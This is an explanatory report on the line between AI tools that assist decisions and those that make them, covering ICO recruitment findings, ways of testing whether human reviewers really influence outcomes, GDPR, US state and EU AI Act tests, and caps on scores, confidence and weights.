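# When AI may assist a decision and when it may make one: limits on AI outputs, human review and notice to affected people

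## What separates an AI that helps with a decision from one that makes it?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, check benefit claims, set credit limits and read medical scans. In some cases a person weighs the system's result with other information before deciding, while in others the result determines the outcome and a person only signs it off. Regulators attach different duties to these two arrangements, but the same software can be used either way, and the people running it can be wrong about which arrangement they have.

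On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, called on businesses to review their automated hiring in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). The call was based on the ICO's report *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that employers who thought their tools supported decisions were in practice using them to make the decisions. Most of the employers held this view, because hiring managers had to review the tools' scores, usually on a dashboard, and pick by hand who went through to the next stage.

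The ICO's case study involves a tool that labels each job applicant red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the applicant's answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but reads the greens first, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated, even though the manager made each one. So the same tool helped with the decisions about green applicants and made the decisions about red ones. The red applicants also have the most to lose from a mistake in the score.

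The employers volunteered, and the ICO neither audited nor investigated them, so the finding doesn't establish a national rate. The ICO claims only that many employers are "likely" relying on automated decisions. But the finding casts doubt on statistics that depend on how organisations describe their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the same month, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024 (10% among large firms). It adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that true automation is rare because people stay involved. The recruitment evidence weighs against that inference, because a person can be involved in the process without taking part in the decision. The ICO also cites a survey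 by Zinc, a background-checking platform, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The two surveys cover different populations, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the 1% figure. The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

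### Outputs and decisions

An *output* is what the AI system produces about a case: a score, a rank, a label or a recommendation. A *decision* is the conclusion that takes effect on somebody, such as an invitation to interview or a refusal of credit. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reads "decision" broadly but excludes the mechanical application of a rule that a person has already fixed. If a business accepts only certain payment cards, the business made that decision and the terminal merely applies it. But if a lettings platform's system weighs a tenant's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease, the system makes the decision, because no person had reached a view about that tenant.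 The guidance may still change. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the regulator, now called the Information Commission, described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Use of an AI output is *assistive* when a person weighs the output with other information and can decide differently, and sometimes does. A decision is *automated* when it follows from the output without a person really influencing it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system to reach decisions. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the output.

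These definitions depend on influence, which dashboards don't show, so deployers tend to report activity instead. In government research that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% said they check them significantly, and only 2% reported no oversight at all. The manager in the case study could truthfully have reported checking outputs too.

### Why agreement does not settle it

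A better test is how often the final decision would change if the AI's output were different. A person is making the decision if it would almost never change, but the AI is making it if it would almost always change, however many people approve it along the way. Most useful tools will fall in between, since a deployer has little reason to buy a tool that never changes anyone's mind. No particular percentage marks the border between helping with a decision and making it.

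How often a reviewer agrees with an AI tool doesn't show whether the tool is helping with decisions or making them. Suppose a tool marks each of 1,000 applications "advance" or "reject", and two reviewers each agree with it in 980 cases (98%) and override it in 20. Anna reads every file and forms her own view. Ben reads 20 files properly, disagrees with the tool on all of them, and accepts its output on the other 980 without reading them properly. If every output were reversed, Anna's decisions would stay the same, while Ben's would change in 980 cases.

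To tell them apart, the deployer can have reviewers judge some cases without seeing the tool's output. Suppose it picks 200 applications at random, hides the tool's answers, and later compares them with each reviewer's decisions. Anna still agrees with the tool about 98% of the time, because she never needed it. Ben now has to read the files, and his decisions match the tool's in, say, 80% of cases. With 200 cases, the sampling error on Ben's figure is roughly plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 cases, the error would be about 11 points, and the evidence would be weaker.

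The gap understates Ben's dependence on the tool. Call the share of decisions that would flip with the output *f*. As long as reviewers never react *against* an output out of contrariness, *f* is at least the agreement rate with the output visible minus the rate with it hidden:

*f* ≥ 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18

Ben's true *f* is 0.98. The comparison misses the rest because he would have reached the same answer in most of the files he copied if he had read them. When the gap is zero, a reviewer who copies everything but would have reached the same answers alone looks just like Anna in this test. The tool has changed none of that reviewer's decisions, but nobody will stop it when it is wrong. Detecting such a reviewer requires deliberately wrong outputs, which a deployer can plant in practice files or closed cases but should not use on live applicants.

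Averages can also hide the problem the ICO found. If half the applicants are green and half are red, an overall gap of 18 points could mean no gap among the greens and a 36-point gap among the reds. The deployer has to run the comparison separately for each kind of output.

Some interfaces routinely collect blind judgements by making the reviewer commit to an answer before the output appears. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) discusses this design as a way to keep people thinking. The workshop paper, which argues a position and reports no experiment, cautions that the system's analysis still happens apart from the reviewer's, so the reviewer must make sense of a finished answer afterwards.

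### Levels of automation

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. A scale from the 1970s has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting with no human involvement. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and argues that each stage can be automated to a different level. The recruitment tool analyses answers with no human help, but selection is manual for a green applicant and close to automatic for a red one. Any single label for the whole system, such as "decision support", is therefore wrong about some stage or some applicants.

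The label can also describe what the designers intended rather than what they built. Holmberg and colleagues argue that designers often automate a decision by accident while trying to support it. Once the system does both the analysis and the selection, the person's job changes from working out an answer to supervising the system that produces it.

### Scores, errors and confidence

A handful of terms describe how systems rate cases and how they go wrong. The examples are invented.

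| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number that the system gives a case | An applicant gets 72 out of 100 for fit |
| Threshold | The cut-off that turns scores into categories | Anything under 40 shows as red |
| False positive | The system finds what it is looking for where it is absent | A fraud tool flags an honest benefit claim |
| False negative | The system misses what it is looking for | A screening tool passes a scan that contains a tumour |
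| Confidence | The system's own estimate of the probability that its output is right | The tool puts 90% on "unsuitable" being correct |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct outputs | Of 100 labels at 90% confidence, about 90 prove correct |
| Coverage | The share of cases that the system settles without sending them to a person | The tool settles 700 of 1,000 cases, so coverage is 70% |
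| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt | A recruiter rejects a red applicant whose CV lists exactly the experience the job needs |

A score is easy to confuse with the confidence attached to it. A fit score of 40 is a claim about the applicant, and a tool can attach high or low confidence to that claim.

Which error hurts the affected person depends on what the system is designed to identify. In fraud detection, false positives cost honest claimants money. If a hiring tool is designed to identify suitable people, the harm comes from false negatives, which are good applicants the tool rejects. Raising the hiring threshold produces more of these rejections but sends fewer unsuitable people to interview. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses the mix of errors for every applicant before anyone applies. Although this choice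 affects outcomes, the ICO does not count it as human involvement in the decision, because design work happens long before any individual case and cannot change a specific result.

In a 2019 blog post, the ICO described automation bias as what happens when users stop using their own judgement because they believe a system rests on maths and data, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO wanted reviewers to weigh up and interpret each recommendation rather than "routinely" apply it. The manager in the 2026 case study had similar training but still skimmed the reds.

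### Before the decision and after it

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns organisations against confusing human involvement with human intervention. *Human involvement* is a person's part in a decision before it takes effect. *Human intervention* is a person's review of an automated decision after the system has made it, at the affected person's request.

In one of the ICO's examples of human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. In its example of an automated decision, a bank's system raises or refuses to raise a customer's credit limit in real time, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. Human involvement has to reach every case, so the ICO rejects occasional spot checks as a substitute, because they leave the unchecked cases with no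 human involvement.

Human intervention reaches only the people who request it. To do so, they need to know that a system made the decision and have some reason to think it was wrong. The ICO suggests that deployers track how often reviewers change decisions on request, since frequent changes may mean the system has a fault. But people who challenge a decision are not a random sample of those it affected, and a low number of reversals may only mean that few people knew they could complain.

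### Caps, referral and notice

One way for a deployer to move a system towards assistance, or to automate with some protection, is to limit the system's output. There is no settled term for all such limits, so *cap* here means any fixed limit on what an output may show, weigh or decide by itself. The employer in the ICO's case study could let the tool advance applicants but never reject them, or hide the colours until the manager has recorded a view. Either cap would take more of the managers' time. If the tool marks 500 of 1,000 applicants red and a proper reading takes six minutes, the managers have 50 more hours of work, and those who skimmed the red applications before may well skim them again.

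*Referral* requires less human review because it sends only some cases to a reviewer and lets the output settle the rest. The condition that sends a case to a reviewer is the *trigger*, such as low confidence, high stakes or a request from the affected person. The employer might refer applicants rated amber and let the tool decide the others. How well this works depends on whether the trigger picks out the cases that the tool gets wrong. If the tool wrongly rated an applicant red with high confidence, no person would review the case.

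That applicant's remaining protection is *notice*, which means the deployer tells them about the use of AI in the decision, either before or after it is made. Notice adds little work per applicant, but it doesn't change how much the output influences the decision. Its value depends on what the applicant can do with the information and on whether the person who handles a complaint reads the file.

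## Where do laws draw the line?

An applicant's legal right to notice, or to have a person review a rejection, usually depends on how much the AI output influenced the decision. The laws below describe that influence with phrases such as "solely", "substantially replace" and "materially influence", rather than a percentage, so the same hiring process can be covered by one law and not by another.

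Suppose an AI tool ranks 400 applicants. A recruiter reads the top 40 applications and rejects the other 360 with one click. A person technically made those rejections, but without anyone reading the applications.

### "Solely automated" in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or performance at work. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

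Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in February 2018, a single human click doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. A decision still counts as solely automated when an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles with no real influence on the result. For the review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to decide differently. The guidelines carry weight with regulators but don't bind courts.

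The UK has put a similar reading into statute. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of its draft guidance, sets out three questions for deployers: whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants deployers to consider these questions together, because a deployer that picks the wrong moment as "the decision" will also check for human involvement at the wrong stage. For example, an employer that treats the job offer as the decision will find plenty of human involvement, even though the decision about the 360 rejected applicants came much earlier.

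One of the ICO's examples is a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the hospital triages patients using the system's prediction without meaningful human involvement, the triage is an automated decision, even though clinicians will presumably see the patients later.

EU and UK law now differ more in the consequences of crossing the line than in where they draw it. The EU prohibits automated decisions with listed exceptions, but the UK permits them in many circumstances if the deployer provides safeguards, with tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health records.

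### When the score is the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates the probability that a person will repay and sends the figure to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

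If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, because it had only prepared the decision, and the lender couldn't have explained a score whose workings it didn't know. The Court avoided this gap in the applicant's protection by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. Under the judgment, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers' loan applications when the score was too low.

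After SCHUFA, a human signature on each refusal doesn't settle whether the limits on automated decisions apply, because the test includes how heavily the signatory relies on the score. The judgment also places duties on the company that understands how the score is calculated. But the Court didn't define what it means to draw "strongly" on a score. Refusing applicants with low scores in almost all cases is enough, but a lender that departs from the score in a third of cases can't tell from the judgment whether it meets the test. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that low scores caused the refusals, because a bank might have refused most of the same applicants on income alone.

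The judgment concerned only credit scores, but its reasoning isn't specific to credit. One can infer from it that if the recruiter's rejections follow the ranking, the company that supplies the ranking could be the one making automated decisions about the 360.

### The Uber fine

The Dutch Data Protection Authority applied the rule to a company's own system when it fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), it had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending data outside the EU.

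The new fine concerns drivers' accounts that Uber's systems deactivated. Some drivers lost access temporarily after the systems flagged them for suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare. Others lost access temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, and it considered the effect on drivers significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything.

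Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine, and has said it will appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also pointed to its human reviews and to drivers' opportunities to dispute a suspension. A review that happens only after a driver complains is human intervention, but it doesn't make the original suspension less automated. Whether Uber automated permanent deactivations is a factual dispute that the appeal may have to resolve.

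Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and includes the fraud suspensions. The fine is so large relative to the number of deactivations Uber cites because the authority calculated it as a fraction of the company's 2025 turnover. Reuters ranks it as the second-largest fine under the GDPR.

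The case offers little guidance for employers with a human reviewer. The authority found no human involvement in the deactivations it penalised, so it didn't need to decide how superficial a review can be and still count as human involvement.

### American tests

California's privacy regulations describe what the human has to do. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with rules on technology that uses computation to "replace human decision-making or substantially replace human decision-making" in significant decisions. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the three conditions for that involvement:

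- The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who reads every file but doesn't know what the score measures fails the test. So does one who understands the score but needs a manager's permission to depart from it. A recruiter who meets all three conditions and still follows the ranking every time passes, because the conditions cover the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority, not how much the output affects the result.

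New York City's Local Law 144, in force since January 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. If an employer gives an AI score and an interview equal weight, the tool falls outside the law, but raising the score's weight to 51% would bring it inside. The employer chooses the official weights, and a rejected applicant cannot easily check whether the interviewer followed them.

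The test in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is much broader. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that a deployer uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or limiting the options.

The state then had to decide how small a factor could be and still count. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two standards. Under the stricter one, the Act would cover any output whose impact was more than trifling, trivial or incidental, even if other factors mattered far more. Under the looser one, an output could fall outside the Act if it wasn't a substantial factor and independent information played a significantly larger role. An employer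 that gives an AI score a tenth of the weight in a decision would probably be covered under the stricter standard, but would have a good argument that it wasn't under the looser one.

The Department's draft of 6 October presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the tool ranks or scores a person, the decision maker reviews the output, and the decision matches it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence or reached a result that departed from the output. Instructions telling staff to treat the output as authoritative count against the employer. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the draft as closer to California's standard than the August text was, though California has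 no such presumption.

The presumption applies even to careful employers. *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Jackson Lewis, describes an example from the draft in which a tool scores candidates for promotion and the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files. The draft still presumes that the score influenced the decision.

A law's scope depends on more than how much AI influences a decision. Colorado's employment category covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and the Act excludes certain activities that use fraud-prevention technology. Suspensions like Uber's might therefore fall outside the Act, even if humans had little or no part in them. California's privacy regulations extend to independent contractors. Their list of significant decisions includes hiring, suspension and termination, according to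 a National Law Review comparison of state laws.

### California's duty to corroborate

California has also passed an employment law, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It covers only discipline and dismissal, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer "primarily relies" on an output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

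This requires more of the reviewer than approval does, because the reviewer has to find support for the output before anyone can act on it. That support can come from personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the reviewer may also use the data that produced the output. The choice of source can determine whether the reviewer catches an error. If a faulty clock recorded an employee as absent, checking the system's attendance score against the clock's records will support the incorrect score, while interviewing the employee's supervisor might reveal the mistake.

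SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to define it. Once there is evidence that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system, or that it complied with the review and notice duties. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

### The EU AI Act looks at the system

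The tests so far concern how someone used an output in a decision, but the EU AI Act, which regulates AI products as well as their use, classifies a system before anyone uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

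A system qualifies for the exemption only if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. It needs to meet at least one of these conditions. A tool that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The exemption is never available to a listed system that profiles people, so a tool that ranks the applicants wouldn't qualify.

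Although the phrase is nearly the same as Colorado's, the AI Act leaves the employer much less room to argue. Even if a recruiter reads all 400 applications, the ranking tool stays in the high-risk category. This removes the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but it also means that adding a real one doesn't change the classification.

### One recruiter under seven tests

The table applies each law's test to the recruiter's 400 applicants, assuming the law otherwise covers the employer. The results are interpretations of the legal texts, since no court has ruled on this example.

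| Law | Test | The 360 rejected unread | The 40 whose applications the recruiter read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision "based solely" on automated processing | Very likely covered | Outside, unless the recruiter merely follows the ranking |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "No meaningful human involvement" | Covered on the ICO's draft reading | Outside if the reading could change the result |
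| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered, because nobody analysed the other relevant information | Outside if the recruiter meets all three conditions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output "materially influences" the decision | Covered | Presumed covered where the decision matches the ranking, under the October draft |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Output "substantially assists or replaces" discretion | Covered, because the rank was the only factor | Covered only if the rank outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions |
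| California SB 947 | Employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on the output | Outside, because the law doesn't cover hiring | Outside for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | System doesn't materially influence decisions | No exemption | No exemption |

The employer's best argument about the 360 is that the recruiter set a rule, "read the top 40", and the software only applied it. The ICO accepts this kind of argument for a payment terminal that refuses certain cards. But the terminal only checks a card's type, and the business has already decided which types to refuse. The recruiting tool evaluates each applicant against all the others, and the recruiter's only view of applicant 41 comes from that ranking.

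The laws that cover hiring largely agree about the 360 but differ on the people whose files the recruiter read with the ranking in view. If the recruiter invites the top ten to interview, California's regulations don't cover those decisions as long as the recruiter knows how to interpret the ranking, analyses it along with the other relevant information, and has the authority to depart from it. Colorado's October draft would presume that the ranking influenced even those decisions until the employer showed otherwise.

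If the tool ranked employees, California's SB 947 would apply. From July 2027, the law will forbid employers from relying solely on the tool's output to dismiss workers, for example by dismissing the 20 lowest-ranked with one click.

### What narrow and broad tests cost

A narrow test makes nominal review attractive to employers. Opening each of the 360 unread applications for 20 seconds would take the recruiter two hours, while reading them properly, at six minutes each, would take 36. If the two-hour review were enough to escape Article 22, the employer would save 34 hours. The applicants would be worse off than under open automation, because nobody would have exercised any judgement about them and they would have lost their right to demand human intervention.

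A requirement of "meaningful human involvement" formally rules this out, but enforcing it is harder. A regulator has to establish what the recruiter did in those 20 seconds, and the ICO's recruitment findings suggest that employers can be sincerely wrong about their own practice. Colorado's presumption and SB 947's burden of proof address this by making the employer produce the evidence. That seems fair because the employer has the logs, while the rejected applicant has only a rejection email. In August, Colorado's Department of Law listed a particularly useful kind of evidence under its stricter standard, a judgement the decision maker recorded before seeing the output. A reviewer's note that reads "I considered the whole file" is much weaker evidence, but employers may end up collecting many such notes.

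A ban on automated decisions also gives employers a strong reason to claim that a human makes the decisions. The UK's more permissive rules weaken that reason, because an employer can admit to automation and provide the safeguards. Applicants might be better off under rules that let employers automate openly than under a ban that employers evade, but only if the safeguards work.

Broad tests, by contrast, can cover too much. SB 26-189 needs a long list of exclusions to avoid regulating calculators, spell-checkers and antivirus software. The manager in the promotion example, who interviews every candidate, may still have to send notices and offer a further review of adverse decisions where that is commercially reasonable. This adds costs to a process that already gives people most of what the law is meant to secure. It could also discourage employers from using scores to check their managers'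 decisions, which is one of the better uses for such a tool.

The Act's exclusions also leave gaps. For example, it doesn't cover tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can hurt their chances as much as a low score, and the recruiter may never notice. Colorado's August proposal partly addressed this by treating any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion as an inference. A summary that calls someone "inexperienced" could therefore count as an inference, but a factually correct summary with an important omission might not.

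A broad test is easier to justify when it triggers light duties. California's civil rights regulations on employment cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, according to the National Law Review's comparison. They mainly require employers not to discriminate unlawfully, a duty employers already have. SB 947 instead imposes heavier duties the more an employer relies on the output, so an employer who gives it a minor role has no duty to corroborate it. This structure is sensible, but its middle category depends on an undefined phrase, and there will be no evidence about how it works before July 2027.

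### Dates and unfinished rules

| Law | Applies from | Decisions or uses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| New York City Local Law 144 | 1 January 2023 | Hiring and promotion |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | 5 February 2026 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Finance, housing, education, work and health care |
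| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Similar fields, plus insurance and essential government services |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal |
| EU AI Act, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | Listed uses, including recruitment |

Colorado's date is the least certain in practice. xAI, an AI company, challenged the state's original 2024 AI law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a court order entered on 27 April bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement or investigations under either the original law or its replacement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order doesn't invalidate the Act. On this description, the attorney general can't pursue violations from that period even after it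 ends.

The Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), and they become final 20 days after publication. The October draft's presumption on material influence may have changed in the adopted text, so employers shouldn't rely on the draft. Adoption also gave xAI 28 days, until about 17 December, to seek its injunction, though it may not file, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

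In the UK, the statute is in force but the ICO's final guidance is late. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but the Information Commission still listed it as forthcoming in mid-November. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq. Courts will have to take that code into account, so its explanation of "meaningful" involvement will carry more weight than the one in the draft guidance.

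The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it wouldn't move the line between assisted and automated decisions. It would restate the article as a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions, and would let them rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The package's amendments to the AI Act have become law and account for the December 2027 date in the table. The GDPR amendments are in a separate bill that still appears to be under negotiation. In October, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as the EU's restriction on automated decisions.

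## How can the influence of an AI output be limited?

An employer that wants its recruiters to decide for themselves can hide an AI score or reduce its weight. It can let the tool advance applicants but not reject them, or require other grounds for each rejection. It can also avoid automating its most important decisions. Here, "cap" covers all of these measures, although the word usually means a numerical maximum, like the spending limits some companies set for AI agents.

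One objection to each of these limits is that it discards accurate information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a decision maker who reasons perfectly can't expect to do worse by using free information. A cap can't be expected to improve such a person's decisions and may make them worse. But real reviewers are prone to automation bias, so a cap is worth having if it prevents more errors from that bias than it causes by hiding good information. Whether it does depends on the reviewers, the system and the type of cap.

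### Limits on what the reviewer sees

Turnitin sells software that estimates how much of a student's text an AI wrote. In the first six weeks after its launch in April 2023, the software processed 38.5 million submissions, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Turnitin found that false positives were more common at low scores, so it put an asterisk beside every score under 20%, but teachers could still see the number. For scores from 1% to 19%, reports generated since July 2024 show only the asterisk and highlight no passages. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view*, results in this range are less reliable, and the change is meant to reduce misinterpretation.

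A score of 15% means that the software attributes 15% of the text to AI, but a teacher could misread it as a 15% chance that the student cheated. About 35 million of the early submissions, just over nine tenths, scored below 20%. If 1% of those had wrongly received a low score above zero, teachers would have had 350,000 misleading scores to interpret.

A teacher can no longer distinguish an essay at 2% from one at 19%, which seems a small loss if the numbers were unreliable anyway. A bigger weakness is that the asterisk still shows that the score wasn't zero, and a suspicious teacher may act on that. The cap also treats similar scores very differently, because a student at 19% gets an asterisk while a student at 20% gets a number and highlighted passages.

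Showing scores in broad bands hides differences that are too small to mean anything. If a fit score is only accurate to within five points, showing both 61 and 64 as "medium" stops a recruiter from choosing between two applicants based on noise. But bands can also increase an output's influence, because they exaggerate the differences at their edges and a label can suggest a decision that a number wouldn't. The tool in the ICO's recruitment case study showed the manager only three colours, and the manager barely read the applications marked red.

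A deployer can also cap the confidence that a system displays, for example at 90%. The cap corrects the display if outputs marked 99% are right only 90% of the time. But if they are right 99% of the time, the cap makes errors look ten times as common as they are, and reviewers waste time on cases that rarely need review. Where the deployer has enough past cases to check, recalibrating the system is better than a cap because it preserves the difference between 91% and 99%. A cap makes more sense for a new system with no track record.

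Language models often express confidence in words instead of numbers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much the wording affects people's confidence in an answer. They gave 301 people in the US 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and the researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

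When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, a participant had about a 59% to 60% chance of being more confident in the correct one, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models' outputs left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

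In a second experiment, the researchers made the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probability. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A deployer that adds a cautious phrase to a long, fluent justification may therefore weaken the phrase's effect.

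Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants were better at judging which answers to trust. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, but their answers were no more accurate in this subset. They chose the model's answer in 82% of all responses. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. UC Irvine (2025), in its summary of the study, describes the wording as linked to the models' confidence during the experiment, but the researchers made that link afterwards, in a simulation.

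Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the models are now several generations old, so the figures may not apply to a radiologist using a current system. But the result fits the explanation that a well-placed "I am not sure" helps people recognize when to distrust an output, which improves the decision only if they have another way to find the answer.

### Limits on weight

Some organisations add an AI score to a human score and give the AI a small share of the total. Suppose an employer computes

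*S* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *A* is the AI's score, *H* is the interviewer's score, both out of 100, and *w* is the AI's weight. With *w* = 0.3, the employer might tell applicants that the interview counts for 70% of the result.

But a score only affects the ranking if it differs between applicants. If every interviewer gave every applicant 65, the interview would count for nothing, whatever its weight. Interviewers often do bunch their scores in the middle of the scale, while software may use the whole range. Suppose the AI's scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points and the interviewers' scores have one of 5. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is

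Var(*S*) = (0.3 × 20)² + (0.7 × 5)² = 36 + 12.25 = 48.25

The AI supplies 36 of the 48.25, or about 75%. An applicant with 70 from the AI and 60 from the interviewer gets a total of 63. A second applicant with 50 and 68 gets 62.6 and loses, even though their interview score was more than one and a half standard deviations higher and the first applicant's AI score was only one standard deviation higher.

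The table shows how the AI's influence changes with its weight. The middle columns use the raw scores. The "disagreements" column covers pairs of applicants whom the AI and the interviewer rank differently. It gives the share of these pairs in which the total ranks the applicants in the AI's order, assuming both scores follow a normal distribution. In the last column, the employer first rescales both sets of scores to the same spread.

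| Official AI weight | AI's share of variance, raw scores | Disagreements the AI wins, raw scores | AI's share of variance, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 75% | 66% | 16% |
| 50% | 94% | 84% | 50% |

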